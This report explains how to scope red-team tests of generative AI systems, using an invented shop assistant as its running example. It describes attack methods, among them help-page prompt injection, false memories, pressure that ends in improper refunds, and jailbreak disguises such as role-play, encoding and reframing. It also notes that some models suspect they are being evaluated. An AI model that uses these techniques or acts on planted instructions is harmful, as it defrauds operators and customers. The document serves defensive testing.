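# Single-turn, multi-turn and ecosystem-level attacks: setting the scope of a generative AI red-team engagement

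## What the three scopes are

Red teaming means attacking something on its owner's behalf, so that the owner learns of its weaknesses before a real attacker does. The US military used the term "red team" in the 1960s for the side that modelled the Soviet Union, and computer security later borrowed it. A generative AI red-team engagement applies this practice to systems that produce text, images, code or actions from whatever input they receive. The owner and the testers agree on a target, a period, a budget and rules. The testers then try to get the target to do harm, and report what worked.

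Generative AI red-team exercises take many forms. *Red teaming for gen AI harms*, from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, allows for entirely manual exercises and ones that add automated tools, carried out once or several times, with either the model's developer or the company deploying it in charge. These exercises also cover more than conventional security red teaming, which looks for a technical compromise such as a stolen administrator password. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), from the nonprofit software security foundation OWASP, adds harmful, biased and false output to the list of failures worth finding.

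Official definitions leave the scope open. The 2023 US executive order on AI described red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI ...". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) found this description strikingly vague. It compared six published exercises and found little agreement on what to test or how. Some organisations ran one round and others several; some looked for a specific danger, such as a risk to national security, while others looked for any "harmful" behaviour. It also found that testers with a fixed amount of time kept going back to the areas where harmful output came easily, and the harder areas could go untouched. Single messages take the least effort to try, so without a written scope, testers will probably drift towards them.

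### Benchmarks, models and systems

A safety benchmark is a fixed list of inputs with a rule for scoring the replies. Every model faces the same items, so the scores are comparable. Red-teamers instead adjust each attempt based on how the last one failed, and follow up weaknesses that nobody had listed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the document reporting the developer's tests of the model, warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give false comfort, because a model may resist familiar patterns and still be vulnerable to new ones. Anthropic had by then stopped reporting one benchmark of attacks on agents because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases and the results no longer distinguished between them.

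The distinction between a benchmark and a red-team engagement is blurry in practice. The replacement benchmark consists of 1,130 attacks found by participants in a red-teaming exercise, so it is something like a record of an engagement. Benchmarks also have a scope, which users may not notice. Cisco's *Proprietary problems* (2026), a vendor's report, describes three widely used benchmarks (HarmBench, AILuminate and TrustLLM) as single-turn by design.

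The second distinction is between the model and the system around it. The model is the trained network that takes input and returns output. The system includes everything the operator has added around it: the system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), filters, searchable documents, tools, saved memory and access permissions. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 with no system prompt and as customers use it in claude.ai. The product's instructions improved its handling of harmful requests.

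Failures can also occur entirely outside the model. OWASP cites exploits of Microsoft Copilot, shown at the Black Hat security conference in 2024, that exposed sensitive data mostly through weak search permissions rather than the model itself. A team that tested only the model would have missed them. OWASP's *AI security testing* therefore recommends sending attacks through the same interface as production traffic, so that the filters are active, and using the production model version, prompts, tools and permissions.

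### The scopes in symbols

Write *x* for a message to the target, *y* for its reply, and *f* for the target in a stated version and configuration, system prompt included. In a single-turn attack the reply depends on one message:

> y = f(x)

*Attack Atlas* stays within this case: *Attack Atlas* (2024) is a taxonomy of single-turn input attacks only. In a multi-turn attack the reply at turn *t* depends on the new message and on the history *h*, which holds all the earlier messages and replies:

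> yₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ), where hₜ = (x₁, y₁, …, xₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁)

The target's own replies are part of that history. Each one becomes input to the next, and an attacker can build on this. *Strategize Globally, Adapt Locally* (2025) makes the same distinction between one turn and several, and lists tracking the conversation's state among the difficulties of running the longer attack. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) also sorts attacks by turn count, and recommends single-turn testing mainly for applications that have no memory and don't use earlier messages.

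An ecosystem-level test has more inputs, and a second kind of output:

> (yₜ, aₜ) = f(xₜ, hₜ, dₜ, oₜ, mₜ, gₜ)

Here *d* is text retrieved from a knowledge base, *o* the results that tools return, *m* the memory saved from earlier conversations, *g* the messages from other agents, and *a* the actions the system takes, such as making a payment or changing a file. Someone other than the user can now write part of the input, since documents, web pages and memories all have their own authors. The harm also no longer has to appear in the reply, because the system may empty an account through *a* while the text of *y* is polite.

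In all three lines, *f* involves chance, so the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. Testers therefore repeat each attempt and report a success rate, whereas a conventional security test could often just record success or failure.

An attacker who sends the same message two hundred times, each time in a fresh conversation, has made two hundred single-turn attempts. The history is empty every time, and the message that finally works would have worked alone. The retries belong in the attempt budget. An attacker who splits a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces, asks for each piece in a separate conversation and then combines the answers has made one multi-turn attempt, because the harm depends on all the messages together. The symbols alone would suggest single-turn, since the history is again empty each time.

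### One rule for two questions

The three scopes classify attacks by two separate properties, although their names look like levels on a single scale. "Single-turn" and "multi-turn" describe how many turns an attack takes. "Ecosystem-level" describes an attack that reaches beyond the conversation, whether it takes one turn or fifty.

Practitioners already advise treating the attack surface and the number of turns as independent. For agent-based systems, OWASP recommends testing injected instructions on every external surface (user input, retrieved documents, tool outputs and messages between agents) and running single-turn and multi-turn sequences separately.

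In the rest of this report, an attack is ecosystem-level if a component other than the conversation is its entry point or the place where the harm happens. Otherwise, it is single-turn if it uses one turn and multi-turn if it uses more. Ecosystem-level attacks also carry a single-turn or multi-turn label, because a tester who has tried only one-turn attacks on a tool has learned little about what a long conversation could make that tool do.

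The system prompt and any filters that only pass or block text count as part of the target, so getting a model to recite its system prompt is still a single-turn or multi-turn attack. The label also stays the same when another component is running but the attack neither enters through it nor does harm there. For example, an assistant might fetch a harmless document while a user talks it into writing abuse.

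Harm can occur in stored data even when the attack doesn't change it. If a user asks in plain language for another customer's records and the search function returns them, the attack is ecosystem-level. OWASP considers a retrieval system to have failed if it returns unauthorised text, even if the model then declines to repeat it, because the data has already crossed the boundary meant to contain it.

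### A shop's assistant, and four awkward cases

The rest of this discussion uses an invented example. An online shop sells its own goods and those of outside sellers, and has an AI assistant on its website. The assistant answers questions from help pages, which the outside sellers can edit. It can issue refunds of up to $200 without approval. It remembers customers from one conversation to the next. When a case is too hard, it passes the customer to a second agent, which can change orders.

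In the symbols above, the help pages supply *d*, the refund function returns *o*, the customer notes are *m* and the second agent's messages are *g*. Refunds and order changes are the actions *a*.

Most attacks on this assistant are easy to sort. These four are less so.

| Case | Way in | Where the harm happens | Label | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long message containing an invented dialogue | Conversation | Reply | Single-turn | 1 |
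| A conversation that ends in an improper refund | Conversation | Refund function | Ecosystem-level | Several |
| A poisoned help page | Help page | Reply to an honest customer | Ecosystem-level | 1 |
| A false memory that takes effect a week later | Memory | Reply | Ecosystem-level | At least 2, in two conversations |

In the first case a customer pastes in a made-up chat in which the assistant has already agreed to write fake product reviews, and asks for the next one. It looks like a multi-turn attack, since the text is full of turns. But the target has received one message and will give one reply, and the "history" is just part of *x*. A tester who files this under multi-turn will credit the engagement with conversation testing that never took place. (Some programming interfaces let the caller supply the earlier turns directly, the assistant's supposed replies included. That is still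 one message and one reply, though the forged history deserves a note in the record. The shop's customers can only type.)

People are most likely to disagree about how to classify the second case, in which a customer pressures the assistant over eight messages until it issues a $180 refund that the shop does not owe. Under the rule, this is an ecosystem-level attack, with eight turns as its second label, because the money left through the refund function. Some people may call it multi-turn because everything the attacker did took place in the conversation.

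The choice affects how the tester checks for success. A judge who reads only the transcript may count a refund that the assistant announced but that never went through, or miss one that it issued without mentioning. OWASP similarly says that testers generally detect downstream effects better where they occur than by scanning the model's output. If the assistant had only promised the money, without calling the refund function, the attack would be multi-turn because no other component of the system would have taken part. The promise could still cost the shop money if a court held it to be binding.

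In the third case, a dishonest seller edits a help page to include an instruction telling the assistant to give customers the seller's own address for returns of other sellers' goods. A customer then asks one ordinary question and gets the wrong address. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, the attacker never sends the assistant a message, and the victim takes the only turn. The harm appears in the reply, as in a single-turn attack, and only the entry point makes the case ecosystem-level. A team that only sends hostile messages through the chat window will not test this path.

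The false memory is the hardest of the four cases to classify. On Monday a customer falsely mentions that the shop has exempted him from returning goods, and the assistant saves this as a fact about him. A week later he opens a new conversation and asks how to get his money back, and the assistant confirms in writing that he can keep the goods. The false statement began in the first conversation, but it entered the second, where the failure occurred, through memory. A tester can settle such cases by clearing the memory between the two conversations and trying again. If the attack now fails, memory was the way in. If it still works, the attacker's messages in the second conversation were persuasive enough on their own, and the tester should classify the attack by its turns.

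### How other people divide the field

OWASP's guide has four parts, divided by the layer in which a weakness lies: model evaluation, implementation testing, infrastructure assessment (elsewhere called "system") and runtime behaviour analysis. Model evaluation covers toxicity, bias, alignment and the defences built in during training. Implementation testing covers guardrails and the data used for retrieval, so the poisoned help page belongs there. The improper refund would fall under system, which includes the model's interactions with other components and its excess powers to act. Runtime analysis covers how people and several AI components behave together, including people's over-reliance on the system's output.

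The ecosystem-level scope therefore spans three of OWASP's four areas, and OWASP does not divide them by turn count. The guide also covers work outside all three scopes, such as checking where a model came from and whether its training data is secure. A team can use both schemes together, with OWASP's areas to decide where to look and the three scopes to decide what kind of attack to send.

A second OWASP document, the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, divides an engagement by time. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* project lists it as a methodology of eight phases. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, these run from planning and scoping through reconnaissance, mapping of the system's surfaces and exploitation to reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust says that in one phase, testers check whether a compromise can outlast a single chat session by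 corrupting an agent's memory or tools. The false-memory attack would belong in that phase. NeuralTrust described version 1.0 as open for public comment in July 2026, so details may change.

Anthropic's system cards come closest to the three scopes, but the match is imperfect. The Claude Opus 5 card of July 2026 has separate headings for single-turn requests and multi-turn testing, followed by a section on agentic safety. Anthropic's June 2026 card and another of its 2026 cards have the same layout. The agentic safety section covers both users who ask an agent to do something malicious and outsiders who hide instructions in material that the agent reads. Both attacks are ecosystem-level by the sorting rule, the first because the harm happens through tools and the second because of its entry point. No heading in that section covers memory saved between conversations or messages between agents,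 both of which the shop's owner would need to test. Some of the multi-turn conversations also have no attacker. In the suicide and self-harm tests, the simulated user may be a person at risk.

The word "ecosystem" needs the most care because NIST, the US standards institute, uses it differently in an influential document. The generative AI profile (AI 600-1) of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) places risks at the level of a model or system, an application, or the ecosystem, which it defines as "beyond a single system or organizational context". Its examples are effects on labour markets and "algorithmic monocultures", where many organisations rely on the same model and all fail together. If hundreds of shops bought the same assistant and it wrongly refused the same customers everywhere, that would be an ecosystem risk in NIST's sense, and no engagement with one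 shop could establish it. The poisoned help page, which is ecosystem-level in this report, would be at NIST's system or application level.

OWASP refers readers to this NIST passage for help with scoping, but paraphrases its levels as "model, infrastructure, or ecosystem". This drops the application level and adds infrastructure, which NIST does not name. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) uses "ecosystem" more broadly, to cover hardware, software, networks, data and people. A client and a red team could therefore sign a contract for "ecosystem testing" and expect different exercises, so it helps to list the components next to the term.

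No standard defines the division into single-turn, multi-turn and ecosystem-level attacks, and none of the documents above sets out all three categories this way. The distinction between single-turn and multi-turn attacks is well established in the research literature. The ecosystem-level category, and the rule that it takes priority over turn count, are working conventions. Another team could reasonably classify the eight-message refund as multi-turn, as long as it also tested the refund function and recorded doing so.

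## Deciding which scopes an engagement must cover

The sorting rule classifies attacks that have already been described. Before an engagement begins, the owner and the red team have to work out which attacks are possible against the system, and therefore which of the three scopes they need. That depends on the system's connections and who can reach them, not on which techniques the testers know best.

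Published work rarely covers this step. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional cyber red teams. None of the AI papers mentioned a pre-engagement stage, when cyber red teams agree the scope, threat model and rules with the owner. Some of the AI teams may have agreed a scope without writing about it. But *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reports that most efforts focus narrowly on jailbreaks (messages that get a model to break its safety rules) and similar attacks, with limited threat modelling.

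### From connections to attack paths

The procedure has five steps: list the connections, name the people, state the harms, trace the paths from people to harms, and give each path a scope.

For each component, the team asks what the model reads from it, what the model can change through it, how long its content lasts and who can write to it. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) recommends starting from system and network diagrams and following the model's inputs and outputs through the other components. The list for the shop's assistant is below.

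| Component | The model reads | The model can change | What persists | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Messages | Nothing | Nothing after the conversation | The customer |
| Help pages | Page text | Nothing | Until someone edits the page | Staff and outside sellers |
| Memory | Customer notes | Customer notes | From one conversation to the next | The assistant, from what customers tell it |
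| Refund function | Result of the call | Payments up to $200 | The payment | The payment system |
| Second agent | Its messages | Orders, through the agent | The changed order | The agent, from what the assistant passes on |

The last column needs the most care, because people can write to a component they can't open. For example, customers can't open the notes file, but the assistant writes what they tell it into the file.

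The team next considers who could cause harm, including ordinary users who could do so by accident. The shop has dishonest customers and sellers, and honest ones who misunderstand a rule or forget to update a page. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* notes that most AI experts fail to consider insiders. A dishonest employee could edit the same help pages as a seller, so tests of the seller's route cover part of what an employee could do.

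Each harm should be an event that a tester can check for, such as "the shop pays a refund that its policy does not allow", rather than something as vague as "unsafe output". The Japan AI Safety Institute offers seven headings to work through: toxic output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security and robustness. A system that handles no personal data needs less work on privacy. The shop chooses five harms: money paid or promised that it does not owe, customers who lose out by following wrong advice, one customer's data shown to another, unauthorised order changes, and abusive or fraudulent text.

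Four kinds of people and five harms make twenty pairs, and for each pair the team looks for a path from the person to the harm. The Japan AI Safety Institute breaks an attack into three parts: malicious input has to get past the input checks or into a source that the model reads, the model has to produce something harmful, and that output has to get past any later checks and do damage. If the design rules out any one of these, the team can drop the path and note why. For example, if only staff could edit the help pages, outside sellers would have no way to get malicious input to the model. A filter shown on the diagram is not enough reason to drop a path, because nobody has yet tested whether it works.

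These are some of the paths that remain.

| Person | Way in | Harm | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest customer | One message | Fake product review | Single-turn |
| Dishonest customer | Pressure over several messages | Promise of money not owed | Multi-turn |
| Honest customer | Long, confused conversation | Wrong advice about returns | Multi-turn |
| Dishonest customer | Conversation | Improper refund | Ecosystem-level |
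| Dishonest customer | Request passed to the second agent | Change to someone else's order | Ecosystem-level |
| Dishonest seller | Help page | Goods sent to the wrong address | Ecosystem-level |
| Dishonest seller | Help page | Refunds on a rival's goods | Ecosystem-level |
| Honest seller | Out-of-date help page | Customer misses the return deadline | Ecosystem-level |

A dishonest seller could plant an instruction on a help page that makes the assistant offer a refund to anyone who asks about a competitor's product. This route is easy to overlook because sellers never talk to the assistant and have no access to payments. Together, the attack paths cover all three scopes, so the engagement must too.

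### The threat model

The people, harms and paths go into a threat model. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) defines a threat model as a description of the AI system, its relevant vulnerabilities and the contexts in which they might arise, including how people interact with the system. The threat model limits which tests are "fair game" and defines which outputs count as harmful.

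CSET gives two examples from real exercises. The first is a company assistant that can read, write and send email and has access to private data. The attackers know something about the system, and the assistant fails if it follows hidden instructions and sends the attackers company data. The second is a general chatbot with some legal knowledge. Its users mean no harm and may have no legal background, and the chatbot fails if it gives them false legal advice, since a user who relies on it in court could be fined. By the sorting rule, the email assistant needs ecosystem-level tests, while the chatbot needs only conversational tests. A team that tested either product against the other's threat model would learn little about it.

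The definition of failure has to be specific enough for the judge to apply. If the shop's assistant tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a coat, the judge needs the returns policy as well as the transcript to tell whether that is wrong.

Microsoft's AI red team, which has worked on more than 100 generative AI products, describes threats using five categories: the system, the actor, the tactics and techniques, the weakness and the impact. In the returns-address attack, the system is the assistant with its help pages and the actor is a seller. The technique is indirect prompt injection, the weakness is that the assistant treats page text as instructions, and the impact is a customer's lost parcel. In other cases, the actor can be an ordinary user with no hostile intent. CSET's table has separate columns for the system's privileges and possible defences. The privileges column would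 be useful to the shop because the $200 refund limit largely determines how much one successful attack can cost.

Based on its experience with those products, Microsoft's team advises starting with what the system can do and where people will use it, then working back from the possible impact to the attack. It also found that simple attacks on the whole system often work, so testers shouldn't spend all their effort on sophisticated attacks against the model. Sinha and colleagues argue similarly that attackers go for the weakest link, whether it is AI or ordinary software. They also cite the criticism that jailbreak research often ignores whether an attacker could get the same content from a web search.

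### Open questions, testers and planning

Sinha and colleagues advise teams to make their threat model as specific as possible and to keep to it closely, but a team that does this may miss harms that nobody thought of. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives discovering new risks as one reason for bringing in outside testers. For example, red teaming of GPT-4o's speech feature found cases where the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. A team whose threat model listed only attackers would probably have missed this.

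OpenAI therefore plans its campaigns around open questions as well as known threats. Ideally, each area of testing starts with a hypothesis about "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what". Testers get open-ended instructions in exploratory campaigns, while more structured campaigns specify the areas and threat models in advance. Most owners could combine the two by spending most of the time on the listed paths and a fixed share on free exploration of the same components.

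The questions also determine who should test the system. OpenAI prioritised areas such as the natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous capabilities for GPT-4, while misinformation and bias in pictures mattered more for the image generator DALL-E 3. Ahmad and colleagues say that internal teams generally set the first priorities, and outside experts then narrow or broaden them. The shop needs someone who understands refund fraud and someone who knows how sellers edit help pages, and a team of jailbreak specialists may include neither.

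The Japan AI Safety Institute asks the red team, during planning, to find out how the system uses the model's output, because text on a screen carries different risks from text that another program runs as code. The team also records which sources the model draws on, which plug-ins it has and with what privileges, and what defences already exist. The institute's accompanying *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety Detailed Explanation Document* (2025) turns this into a checklist and adds the system prompt, whether user data goes into training, and the results of other organisations' red teaming.

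The team then settles the conditions of the test:

- **Prior knowledge.** In black-box testing, the testers know nothing about the system's internals; in white-box testing, they know a great deal. A commercial model usually permits only black-box testing, which makes it hard to check for personal information from its training data.
- **Environment and access points.** The live service is the most realistic place to test, but testing there can slow it down or damage it. A staging copy is safer, though its results may differ. The team also lists where attackers could enter, such as the internet or an office network.
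- **Level of confirmation.** The testers may show that an attack is possible, gather evidence that it would probably work, or carry it through to the end. For a refund, this could mean the difference between the assistant's promise and a payment in a test account.
- **Schedule.** The plan should leave time for repairs before release.

### Which features require which scopes

The table below is a shortcut for drafting an initial scope. Its rows are cumulative, so an assistant with conversation history and memory needs the tests in the first row as well as those in the history and memory rows. The tests are minimums, and no standard prescribes this table.

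| Feature | Scope it requires | Minimum test |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chat, with no history | Single-turn | Harmful requests, direct and disguised, with repeats |
| Long chat | Multi-turn | Gradual pressure, and a forbidden task in harmless-looking pieces |
| Memory | Ecosystem-level, over at least two conversations | Save a false fact, then start a new conversation |
| Documents others can edit | Ecosystem-level | Plant an instruction, then ask an ordinary question as another user |
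| Read-only tools | Ecosystem-level | Hostile text in the results, and requests for data the user may not see |
| Tools that act | Ecosystem-level, with one turn and with several | Try to trigger an improper action, then check the tool's own records |
| Other agents | Ecosystem-level, with one turn and with several | False messages in both directions, and requests beyond the user's authority |

The later rows match threats that OWASP lists as going beyond single-turn testing, such as unauthorised tool use, lasting corruption of memory, spread between agents and abuse of delegated authority. Read-only tools also belong in scope, because their results can bring hostile text into the system and a web search can carry private data out in the query. If the owner has checked that only staff can edit a knowledge base, it doesn't need the test for instructions planted by outsiders, but it still needs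 a test for exposure of records that the user should not see.

### The bare model or the deployed system

Ahmad and colleagues compare four kinds of access for testers, from early versions of a model without safeguards to the released product. Early versions show what the unrestricted model can do while there is still time to act on the findings, but those findings may be out of date once the safeguards are in place. The released product has all its protections, including detection and policy enforcement, but the public is already using it.

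A test of the bare model would miss the poisoned help page, the false memory and the improper refund, just as it would miss the Copilot exploits. It can also make the product look worse than it is by counting harmful replies that a filter would have blocked. Ahmad and colleagues point out that some policies do not show up in a single exchange, because the company enforces them by monitoring use and acting against accounts.

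A test of the deployed system, in turn, can miss weaknesses in the model itself. If a filter blocks 95 of 100 attacks, the testers don't learn whether the model would have refused those 95 anyway. If the owner later loosens the filter because it annoys customers, the model might comply with attacks that the filter used to block.

Testing individual components cannot replace testing the whole system, or vice versa. Sinha and colleagues note that components that are each safe can combine into a vulnerable system, and that good controls can make a system secure even when its components are not. The Japan AI Safety Institute also warns that using a secure model from an outside supplier does not make the whole system secure.

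Its guide recommends that testers first try individual prompts, then adapt the successful ones to the system and its attack scenarios, and finally attack the whole system. This saves effort because many scenarios begin with the same step, such as getting round the system prompt. For the shop, the main test should use the complete assistant in a staging copy. The testers can then repeat the blocked attacks with the filters off to see what the model does by itself.

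### A scope statement for the shop

According to Sinha and colleagues, the owner should define the scope, the desired outcomes and the priorities among threats, with advice from the red team based on its earlier work. These decisions can fit on one page.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | The assistant, release 4.2, with its production system prompt, filters, help pages, memory and refund function, in a staging copy |
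| People | Customers and outside sellers, dishonest or careless; dishonest staff only through the help pages |
| Failures | Money paid or promised against policy; wrong advice that costs a customer money; another customer's data disclosed; abusive or fraudulent text |
| Single-turn tests | Requests for fake reviews, abuse and the system prompt |
| Multi-turn tests | Pressure to promise money; long conversations with confused customers |
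| Ecosystem-level tests | Planted help-page instructions; false memories; other customers' notes; improper refunds, in one turn and in several |
| Evidence of success | Transcripts for replies, stored notes for memory, payment records for refunds |
| Access | Customer accounts, a seller account that can edit help pages, and system logs |
| Excluded | What the second agent does with the requests it receives |
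| Reason | Its operator offers no test copy, and live tests could change real customers' orders |
| Risk that remains | A customer may be able to change someone else's order through the assistant. Testers will record what the assistant passes on, but will not learn whether the agent would obey |
| Review | After any change of model, tool, refund limit or editing rights |
| Risk accepted by | Head of customer service, with name and date |

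The exclusion removes one of the five harms from the tests, so the statement has to describe the remaining risk. A line such as "second agent: out of scope" would leave that risk out. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises documenting high-risk scenarios in the report even when the team decides not to run them. The page should also give the effort each scope requires, because without it the owner can't tell whether the plan is realistic.

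### Two scoping errors

A common error is to test only the chat window of a system that has tools. Suppose the shop's testers send 600 messages and report that the assistant "resisted 98% of attacks". The figure may be accurate, but every attack came from a user and the only evidence is transcripts. The report mentions the help pages, memory and refund function only in its product description. Readers can detect this error by looking for an attack that entered outside the chat, or for a payment record in the evidence. If the report has neither, the 98% applies only to chat replies.

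The available software makes this error more likely. CSET examined 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run tests directly on a target, and warned that tools with a fixed set of prompts may not be able to assess multi-turn interaction. Sinha and colleagues found that existing tools concentrate on the model and ignore much of the software around it. A team that limits its scope to what its tool can test will probably run a chat-only test.

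The opposite error is to declare everything in scope without enough time to test it. The shop's report might then list every component with "no issues found" beside each. The attempt counts, if the report includes them, tell a different story: 540 attempts on the chat, 48 on refunds, nine on help pages, three on memory and none on the second agent. Three failures prove very little. If each attempt on memory had an independent 20% chance of success, all three would still fail about half the time:

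> (1 − 0.2)³ = 0.512

For the second agent, "no issues found" means only that nobody tested it. The remedy is to narrow the scope before the engagement starts and to report the number of attempts for each path. CSET compares the choice to that of a bank testing its vault, which must decide whether it worries more about burglars or smooth talkers if it wants thorough findings about either. If the shop has time for only two of its ecosystem-level paths, the improper refund and the poisoned help page are probably the ones to keep. The false memory then moves to the exclusions, with the reason for leaving it out and the remaining risk.

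## Testing for harm in a single exchange

The shop's scope statement lists three single-turn tests: requests for fake reviews, abusive text and the system prompt. Testers can run thousands of these attempts with little effort, and anyone can resend a message later to check a result. This makes single-turn testing a good way to cover many harms, wordings and languages. It also suits regression tests, in which a team reruns the same requests after an update to see whether anything has got worse.

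Single-turn tests miss anything that depends on a longer conversation, such as gradual pressure, or on another component, such as a planted help page. Isolated test messages may also be recognisable as tests. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that they were being evaluated. Anthropic said this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

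### Writing the requests

The team starts by turning the failures in the scope statement into a list of forbidden behaviours. "Fake reviews", for example, becomes "writes a review in the voice of a customer who never bought the product". For each behaviour, the testers write several requests, from blunt to heavily disguised. They include blunt requests to find out whether an attacker needs a disguise at all.

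Each harmful request also needs a harmless counterpart on the same subject, with similar vocabulary. Without these harmless requests, an assistant that refused every message would get a perfect score.

| Forbidden request | Harmless partner |
|---|---|
| A review by someone who never bought the kettle | Help for a buyer who wants to describe her own kettle's faults |
| An insulting message to a seller | A firm complaint to a seller about a late parcel |
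| The full text of the system prompt | A summary of what the assistant can help with |

Ideally, the permitted and forbidden requests in a pair differ only in what makes one forbidden. One such pair could come from Anthropic's rules for Claude Opus 5, which let the model look for security flaws in source code. Filters block the same search in compiled programs because that is more often an attacker's technique. A tester who tried only compiled programs couldn't tell this rule from a blanket refusal to discuss security flaws.

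Real traffic is a good source of harmless partners because prompts that testers invent may not resemble what customers ask. To measure needless blocking of defensive security work, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related traffic from two older models and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. The shop could do the same with past customer chats, after removing personal details.

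### Why disguises work

Safety training uses examples of requests that a model should refuse, but no set of examples can include every way of asking. Most single-message attacks exploit either this gap or the model's training to be helpful, or both.

Reframing keeps the request but gives it a respectable purpose, such as research or prevention. The same facts about drug doses are useful to a nurse and a poisoner, and the model usually can't verify who is asking. Refusing would fail an honest user, so the invented purpose makes an answer more likely. Persuasion can work without repeated attempts. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the strongest attack on Fable 5.1, the newest model in the study, was PAP, which rewrites a request using persuasion techniques and does not refine it after a refusal.

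In a role-play attack, the attacker asks for harmful text as a character's speech or as part of an imaginary document. Models learn from a great deal of fiction in which villains say harmful things, and staying in character can seem helpful. But people can still use working instructions from a story in real life. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5's failures in several areas were concentrated in requests presented as mock-ups, fiction or role-play. A dishonest seller could exploit this by asking the shop's AI assistant for "sample" reviews to fill a page design, then publishing them as real.

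Encoding changes a request's text, for example into a cipher, altered spelling or computer code, but keeps its meaning recoverable. A filter that looks for forbidden words finds none, and the model may have learned to refuse mainly from ordinary sentences. The attack fails if the model can't decode the message, so a more capable model may be vulnerable where a weaker one was not. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) compares an attack that varies the characters in a request, usually over many attempts, with CodeAttack, which presents the request as code and usually makes one attempt.

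Other languages can expose a similar gap, because developers have less safety training data in some languages than in English. Anthropic's single-turn tests cover Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. All seven have tens of millions of speakers, so good results in them are only weak evidence of safety in languages with fewer speakers. The shop should also test languages its customers don't use, since an attacker can translate the reply.

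An attacker can overload the context by surrounding the request with a large amount of other text, which can weaken the system prompt's influence. If that text contains many examples of an assistant complying, the model may continue the pattern. The customer's invented chat about fake reviews is a short example.

Attackers can combine these methods, so some test requests should too. Testers should record which disguises each request uses, because a failure on a request written in Korean may need a quite different fix from a failure on a role-play request.

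### Running the test and judging the replies

The scope statement names the release, system prompt and filters. Before the first attempt, the team also fixes the temperature (the setting that controls how random the replies are) and records whether the model reasons before answering. The team may also need to check which model produced each reply. Help Net Security reports that when Fable 5.2's filters block a cybersecurity request, Anthropic serves a reply from Opus 4.8 instead, which a tester who missed the switch would attribute to Fable.

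The shop's team might write 12 harmful requests for each of its three behaviours and pair each request with a harmless one, which makes 36 pairs. Because replies vary from run to run, the team would send every request ten times and collect 720 replies.

The judge then decides whether each reply did the forbidden thing. Searching for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and counting every other reply as a success can greatly overstate the success rate, because a reply with no refusal phrase can still be useless to the attacker. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sent unchanged requests several times and found a success rate of 100% when checking only for refusal phrases, but 50% when a language model, Qwen3, graded the answers.

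A phrase search can also count a harmful response as safe, as it probably would have in a case Anthropic describes. Claude Opus 5 declined to help with a campaign of fake social media posts, but explained its refusal in so much detail that the user could learn how platforms detect such campaigns.

People therefore need to read some of the replies, including ones that the judge passed. Suppose the judge marks 20 of the 360 replies to harmful requests as failures. The testers read all 20 and agree, then read a random 68 of the other 340 and find two more failures. The judge has probably missed about ten altogether:

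> 340 × 2/68 = 10

The estimated failure rate rises from 5.6% to 8.3%. This estimate is rough because the sample contains only two failures, but it shows that the judge's instructions need work. The testers should also check the refusals of harmless requests, because the judge may have mistaken a sensible clarifying question for a refusal.

### How success grows with repeated attempts

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

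> P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At *p* = 2%, the chance of at least one success is about 26% after *k* = 15 independent attempts and about 87% after 100. A small failure rate may therefore matter a great deal to an operator who lets attackers retry for free.

But requests differ in difficulty, and very different sets of requests can have the same 2% average. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) distinguishes the success rate for one attempt per request from the rate for *N* attempts, and treats each request's chance of success as unknown. It models these chances with a beta distribution, a curve that can take many shapes between 0 and 1. The table below applies the arithmetic to three invented sets of requests, each with an average success chance of 2% per attempt.

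| How the 2% average arises | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 2% chance | 2% | 26% | 87% |
| Chances follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 9.8 | 2% | 17% | 39% |
| One request in ten has a 20% chance, the rest have none | 2% | 10% | 10% |

The figures show the expected share of requests that succeed at least once. In the last row, further attempts soon add almost nothing, because the vulnerable requests have already succeeded and the others never will. Whenever requests vary in difficulty, using an average rate in the simple formula overstates the growth in this share. Testers should therefore keep separate results for each request.

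Repeated samples also let a team estimate success for smaller attempt budgets without sending more messages. If *s* of the *M* stored replies to a request are harmful, the chance that a random *N* of them include at least one harmful reply is:

> 1 − C(M − s, N) / C(M, N)

Here C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose *N* replies from *M*. If one of the shop's ten replies to a request is harmful, a random sample of five will include it half the time. *Depth, Not Breadth* also gives the average position of the first success as (M + 1)/(s + 1), which is 5.5 in this case.

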